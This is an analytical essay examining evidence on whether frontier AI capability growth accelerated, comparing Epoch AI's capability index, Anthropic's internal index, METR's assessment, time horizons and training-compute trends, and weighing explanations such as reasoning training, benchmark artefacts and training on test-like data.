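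The level jump of 4.7 points is much smaller than the 13.9-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, which has several other sources. GPT-4o scored 1.7 points below the non-reasoning line when it came out, and the line rose by 3.8 points in the seven months before o1. The other 8.4 points are the amount by which o1 exceeded the old trend, and some of those reflect the steeper reasoning line and o1's position above it. If each doubling of training compute adds 2.8 ECI points, as the *Rosetta Stone* paper's average return on compute implies, 8.4 points equal about eight times the compute, close to Ho and Berg's estimate of 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond. The level jump alone equals about three times the compute.

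The slope change is less secure than the level jump, because the non-reasoning slope depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI starts the line there because it considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in the dataset. But GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with the June 2023 version more than four points below the March one. Here is the same fit with different treatments of that one model:

| Treatment of GPT-4 | Non-reasoning slope | Speed-up | Level jump |
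|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 version's score, as published | 6.4 a year | 2.2 times | 4.7 points |
| June 2023 version's score on the March date | 8.3 a year | 1.7 times | 4.8 points |
| Left out | 10.8 a year | 1.3 times | 4.9 points |

The second and third rows are recalculated from the published scores. The level jump hardly changes, but most of the speed-up disappears when GPT-4 is excluded. Excluding it goes too far, because no model beat GPT-4 on the index for almost a year and the estimate should reflect that slow period. But the estimate should not depend so heavily on one uncertain score, and a speed-up factor below 2 is quite possible. The slope for reasoning models is much steadier, falling only from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year when o1-mini is excluded.

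The division into two kinds of model is also rough. Reasoning training, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, as Epoch AI notes, so the split cannot separate their effects. For simplicity, the Epoch AI fit counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including GPT-4.1. This does not affect the reasoning line, because models such as GPT-4.1 were too far behind to set records. Some of the late non-reasoning models may have been trained on the output of reasoning models, which would make the non-reasoning line too steep and understate the speed-up.

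In early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the fitted line predicted a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. A single model would have had to score above 170.8 to be good evidence of a further acceleration. The last record-setting model included in the fit, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the line.

### Anthropic's index and Mythos Preview

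Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, and reports it in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The AECI uses both internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out.

Anthropic's scores rose along a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures reads scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart, a rise of 8 points in two months. Anthropic tried more than one breakpoint:

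| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 a year | 28.8 a year | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 a year | 67.4 a year | 4.28 times |

When the breakpoint moves forward by one model, the later slope more than doubles and the earlier slope barely changes. So few models come after either breakpoint that Mythos Preview largely determines the result. In these data, a one-time jump in level would look the same as a lasting change in slope.

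The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fitted the old trend. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's comparison of new models with a trend line through eight earlier frontier models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not advance Anthropic's frontier, and its score could not be used to tell whether the frontier was now moving faster.

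In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell. He argued that Mythos Preview was a single data point and that its score might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More models were available by 5 November 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic. METR had examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. According to passages Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

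Based partly on other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so METR is describing a further speed-up after the one in 2024.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a factor of 1.7, and METR attributed its higher estimate to including models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi argues that the public models alone are compatible with a step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but that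 the internal models make this interpretation untenable.

Including unreleased models could introduce its own bias. Suppose older models enter the data on their release dates and the newest ones enter three months before they would normally come out. A 12-month period would then contain 15 months of progress, and progress would look 1.25 times as fast as it was. This is unlikely to explain most of the speed-up, because the estimated speed-up was already 1.7 times without the latest models.

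METR sees two other reasons the figure might be too high, Infobae reports. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The second concern resembles the problem with GPT-4 in Epoch AI's non-reasoning line. METR also thinks the figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

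METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

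Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

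On the reasoning line of Epoch AI's public index, scores rise by 12.7 points a year across the seven models released up to October 2025 and by 17.4 across the six released from November 2025 to June 2026. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, near the bottom of METR's range. The comparison is limited because the models come from several companies and a slope through only six of them could easily change with the next release.

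## When the acceleration began and what may explain it

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines and dated the speed-up to 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even the latest date is more than three weeks before that release. Taken at face value, these dates mean reasoning models did not start the acceleration. There is good evidence for two explanations of the early date. The fitting method may have put the break too early, or progress may have sped up before the first reasoning models came out.

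### Why a jump pulls the break earlier

The two lines in this fit must meet at the breakpoint, so the fit cannot represent a sudden rise in level. It can reach a higher level only by starting the steeper line early.

An artificial example shows roughly how large the effect is. In it, scores rise by 6.4 points a year until 12 September 2024, jump by 4.7 points that day and then rise by 14.2 points a year. These values come from the separate lines that Epoch AI fitted to non-reasoning and reasoning models. The best-fitting pair of joined lines for evenly spaced, noise-free scores from early 2023 to late 2025 bends in late May 2024, nearly four months too early. The second line rises by about 16 points a year instead of 14.2 because it also has to account for the jump.

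Those results are close to the real ones. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's date corrected, joined lines fitted to the actual scores bend in early May 2024 and then rise by 16.2 points a year. A jump in September could therefore explain most of why the estimated date is early.

The bootstrap interval does not account for this error. Every resampled dataset goes through the same fit, which does not allow jumps, so the interval reflects the choice of models but not the bias of the method. An interval that ends in August 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the change came before o1-preview.

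The example shows only that a jump is enough to produce the April date. Its slopes come from lines fitted to many of the same scores, and it assumes that non-reasoning models improved at a constant rate, which may be wrong.

### Non-reasoning models were already improving faster

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 include ten non-reasoning models that scored higher than every earlier non-reasoning model:

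| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | 128.5 to 133.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |
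| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 | 124.3 to 136.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, new version | February 2025 | 135.8 | 132.7 to 137.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |

The best score rose by 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus and by 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. A single straight line through all ten models does not show this change. From February 2024 on, non-reasoning models improved almost as fast as the reasoning models that followed, which gained 14 points a year.

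Competition may have contributed to the acceleration. Six of the nine records after GPT-4 came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose best models were well behind OpenAI's in 2023. Their progress advanced the frontier only after they had caught up.

The contrast between the two years depends heavily on GPT-4's uncertain score. Here is the pace in the first year with three different scores for GPT-4:

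| Score assumed for GPT-4 | Pace to February 2024 | Pace over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 126.2 (March version) | 0.3 points a year | 11.2 |
| 121.9 (June version) | 4.8 points a year | 11.2 |
| 120.8 (bottom of the interval) | 5.9 points a year | 11.2 |

Even with GPT-4's score at the bottom of its interval, scores rose almost twice as fast in the second year as in the first. For the pace to have been the same in both years, GPT-4 would have needed a score of about 115.8, five points below that interval.

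But the size of the speed-up also depends on where one divides the period. If GPT-4's true score were 121.9, the next record would have been the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, at 126.0. (The index data date that version to January 2024, while the METR data that Epoch AI published date it to 6 November 2023.) The pace would then have been 6.3 points a year up to November 2023 and 8.9 from then until GPT-4.5, a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

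Leaving GPT-4 out of the comparison gives a larger change. In the older edition of the index, which includes models from before 2023, the frontier rose by 4.1 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3 Opus, and by 10.6 points over the following year. But GPT-3.5's score is even less certain than GPT-4's. If its score were at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, the earlier pace would have been 11.4 points a year, and there would have been no speed-up.

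The later non-reasoning models may have owed some of their gains to reasoning models, as DeepSeek's V3 did. If this explained the faster pace, most of the gain should have come late in the period. But the frontier rose about as fast early on, at 11.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out twelve weeks before o1-preview. It rose at 11.1 points a year from then to GPT-4.5.

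Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also denied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training involved a larger or more expensive model, in a statement that Epoch AI quotes in its notes on training compute. His denial makes it unlikely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from a stronger internal reasoning model. The evidence for an early speed-up is still thin, because the rise was 3.5 points over 16 weeks and the intervals for most of the models involved are about six points wide.

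Borrowing from reasoning models may have mattered more after GPT-4.5, the last model on the non-reasoning line. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 137.1, four points more than the original version three months earlier. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The one that writes out long chains of thought scored 144.8, and the one that does not scored 139.0. The version without long reasoning scored higher than o1-preview, and comparing the two versions would give reasoning a lead of 5.7 points, about as large as the level jump of September 2024.

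Both explanations of the April date can therefore be partly right. Non-reasoning models probably began to improve faster in early 2024, though nobody can measure well by how much, and reasoning models then added a jump. Excluding GPT-4 from the fit makes the non-reasoning line much steeper, but the first reasoning models still start almost five points above it.

### METR's time horizons bend later

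METR's time horizon offers a second way to date the change. To calculate it, METR fits this curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, α is the steepness and σ is the same S-curve as in the capability index. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

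Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. The same method showed a larger change in the capability index about six months earlier.

One reason for the later break date may be that time horizons show no sign of a jump when o1-preview came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes in September. Six weeks later, the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes without o1-style reasoning training. These estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 12 to 41 minutes for o1-preview and 14 to 59 minutes for the new Claude.

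Time horizons also help with the GPT-4 problem, because METR tested much older models. These doubling times come from the horizons in Epoch AI's table, which predate the January 2026 update:

| Period | Change in the horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.15 to 5.4 minutes | 198 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.4 to 19 minutes | 258 days |
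| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 19 to 289 minutes | 132 days |

The horizon grew more slowly after GPT-4 than before it. Since the horizon does not depend on the index's uncertain score for GPT-4, the slow year was probably real. But that year was not typical of the earlier trend, so a comparison that starts with GPT-4 exaggerates the later speed-up.

Horizons grew 1.5 times as fast after June 2024 as they did from 2020 to 2023, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 40%. The ratio is still 1.4 if the later period ends with GPT-5 in August 2025 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon has an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. A speed-up of about 1.5 times is easier to defend than a doubling or tripling.

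### The two measures may share an artefact

Agreement between the capability index and time horizons supports a real acceleration less than agreement between two independent measures would, because the two are closely correlated. The *Rosetta Stone* paper reports that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85. A change in one trend will therefore usually appear in the other, whether the models or the tests caused it.

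In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that the tests may explain the acceleration. He found that the index's benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as its older benchmarks. When the index is fitted without a penalty on extreme values, they are about twice as steep.

The index should be able to correct for this, because it estimates a slope for every benchmark. Lewis is concerned that the new tests also measure something different. Suppose that mathematical ability rises by a steady 16 points a year and every other ability by a steady 8. An index in which mathematics counts for a quarter rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks increase that share to three-quarters, the index rises by 14 points a year, which is 40% faster, even though no ability is improving faster than before. The index's growth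 rate would double only if mathematics went from none of the index to all of it, so a change in the mix of tests is more plausible as a partial explanation than as a full one.

Lewis suggests that METR's tasks have a similar fault. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps in software work that take a person seconds or minutes, and most of the rest are longer projects. A longer project is like a chain of single steps, all of which must succeed. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. A small, steady improvement in single steps can therefore look like a sudden acceleration when models move on to longer tasks.

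Oddly, counting Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%, which supports the idea that the two kinds of task do not fit on one curve. The added successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In its original paper, METR also found a steeper trend when it used only the longer tasks.

The timing fits this explanation less well. In Lewis's chart, progress speeds up once models pass a score of about 25%, where the short tasks run out. But in Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023, and the best models were at about 50% by October 2024, when the fitted trend bends. If the change of task type caused the bend, the bend should have come around the time of GPT-4. The mismatch doesn't rule out this explanation, because the two datasets come from different editions of METR's suite, and a different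 mix of tasks could have put the boundary higher in the older one.

Lewis acknowledges limits to his evidence. Steeper slopes would also appear if model progress had really sped up and benchmarks had happened to become more precise. Much easier or harder benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most testing has involved recent models, leaving few informative scores. He did not recalculate the index with only old or only new benchmarks.

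WeirdML, the only measure that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, as his explanation predicts. The result also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, so it does not favor either explanation.

An artefact of this kind could exaggerate the change in slope, but it does not easily explain the jump. Reasoning models made large gains on MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both predate o1. DeepSeek-R1, released within a month of V3, also scored 6.6 index points higher, and the two models were evaluated on much the same tests.

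### Training on the test task

Newer models may also do better because their developers prepared them for the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from contamination. Training on the test questions themselves is cheating. Developers can legitimately add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because benchmarks use that format, but the resulting model will still score higher than an equally capable one without such practice.

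Their correction is to fine-tune each model on the same task-relevant data before testing, so that differences in preparation mostly disappear. On MMLU, newer models at first seemed to perform better than older ones trained with the same pretraining compute. After the correction, old and new models followed the same scaling law. Sudden "emergent" improvements in large models also largely vanished, including some that the choice of scoring method could not explain.

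This is a serious challenge to the claim of an early speed-up in 2024. If non-reasoning models improved faster from February 2024 because developers had begun training on more test-like material, then the index measured better preparation for tests, not faster progress in general ability. The paper appeared in July 2024, so its results cover models from the disputed period before o1. However, they cover few benchmarks, and nobody has applied the correction to the whole index.

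Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes a stronger form of the practice. AI companies cannot train on a test set, but they can pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks almost identical. The newsletter argues that capabilities in the areas people measure "aren't accelerating, they're continuing", while AI expands into new areas as developers turn to them. If so, an index that keeps adding tests from the areas developers are working on could rise faster even if the pace of research stayed the same.

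The correction is hard to interpret for reasoning models. DeepSeek got most of R1's improvement over V3-Base on AIME by fine-tuning on examples that were mostly written by a reasoning model. Fine-tuning an older base model on the same examples before testing it would probably greatly shrink the gap between it and R1. Under the correction, much of R1's lead would therefore count as an effect of training on the test task.

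Discounting gains from training on benchmark-like problems makes sense when judging whether pretraining has become more efficient. But it would give a misleading picture of what the released model can do, because a model that has learned to solve new olympiad problems can really solve them. Reasoning models did better on new olympiad problems and on most benchmarks, but o1-preview hardly improved on GPT-4o in personal writing. This training seems to help across a broad range of problems with checkable answers and much less on other tasks.

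### Training compute did not grow faster

More training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation and the easiest to check. The compute figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the index scores are from September 2026.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 | 130.0 |
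| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 146.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.49 | 140.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 | 150.0 |

Training compute grew by a factor of 1.8 in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by a factor of 1.7 in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. At the *Rosetta Stone* paper's average of about 9 index points per tenfold increase in compute, this growth would account for 2.3 of the 2.6 points gained in the first step, but only 2.2 of the 21.2 gained in the second. GPT-5's compute is uncertain (2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP), but even the upper figure would account for only 6.5 points.

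The compute estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-4o comes from its benchmark scores. But for compute growth alone to raise the pace from 8 to 15.5 points a year, compute would have had to grow almost seven times as much each year as before. Growth that large should be visible even in rough estimates.

Grok 4 is the main exception to the modest compute growth in the table. xAI trained it with about 24 times GPT-4's compute, but it scored slightly below o3, which had come out three months earlier. A month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 scored higher with far less compute. Large training runs did not drive progress at the frontier in 2025.

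The compute argument is stronger if it includes more than the final training run. The training-compute figures leave out experiments, which Epoch AI considers expensive, and the computation that models use to answer questions. Both could have grown much faster than training compute. Longer answers account for a large part of the gain from reasoning.

### Better data and post-training

If compute supplied about 2 points a year, better methods must have supplied most of the rest. On the same conversion, they would have cut the compute needed for a given capability about fivefold a year before the break and thirtyfold a year after it. A gradual improvement in data is unlikely to speed up that much by itself. Reasoning training is a better explanation for most of the change because it is a specific innovation that arrived at about the right time.

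Data and post-training (the stages after pretraining) are more convincing as causes of the smaller speed-up before o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.8 points above GPT-4 with only about 30% more training compute. GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model from July 2024, roughly matched the original GPT-4. Such improvements continued alongside reasoning training, and gpt-oss-120b later scored 14.5 points above GPT-4 with less than a quarter of its compute.

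The two explanations may overlap. Developers could have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they trained models to write long chains of thought. In that case, the same method would have improved both the earlier models and the reasoning models, and the early break would be the start of the reasoning era rather than a separate event. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strong results on METR's software tasks fit this idea, but Anthropic has not published enough about the model's training to test it.

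### A burst from a low starting point

Even a real speed-up might not last. Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could multiply it cheaply, and that advantage runs out. Here is what a tenfold increase costs at different starting points, if pretraining stays the same:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
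| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 100% | 82% |
| 100% to 1,000% | 450% |

Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning for o3 took about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. For Grok 4, it considers anything from 10% to 100% possible, because a slide from xAI's launch implied that the two stages used equal compute. If the slide was accurate, by July 2025 at least one company could no longer multiply its reinforcement-learning compute without greatly increasing its total training compute. Grok 4 scored level with o3, which also suggests that reinforcement-learning compute alone does not guarantee a large gain.

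The frontier rose faster from November 2025 to June 2026 than in the first year of reasoning models. If the low starting point caused the whole acceleration, the pace should instead have dropped once further increases became expensive, which Josh You thought might happen by about May 2026.

Some of that extra speed came from OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation per answer than the standard versions and set three of the six records in those months. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro version's lead over the standard one grew from 0.3 points for GPT-5 to 3.0 points for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's standard models improved more steadily, gaining 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12.0 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

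The pace held up for at least a year after o3, even without the Pro models. As of the 1 September 2026 data, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, released twelve weeks earlier, but the reasoning frontier had gone almost fifteen weeks without a new record once before. These scores are hard to reconcile with a short burst that ended in early 2026.

A longer burst is still possible. Reinforcement-learning compute may have grown more slowly than in You's forecast, leaving more room for cheap increases, or developers may have paid much more to keep the same pace. Index scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they do not account for cost. Doing so would require figures for the reinforcement-learning compute of successive frontier models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish.
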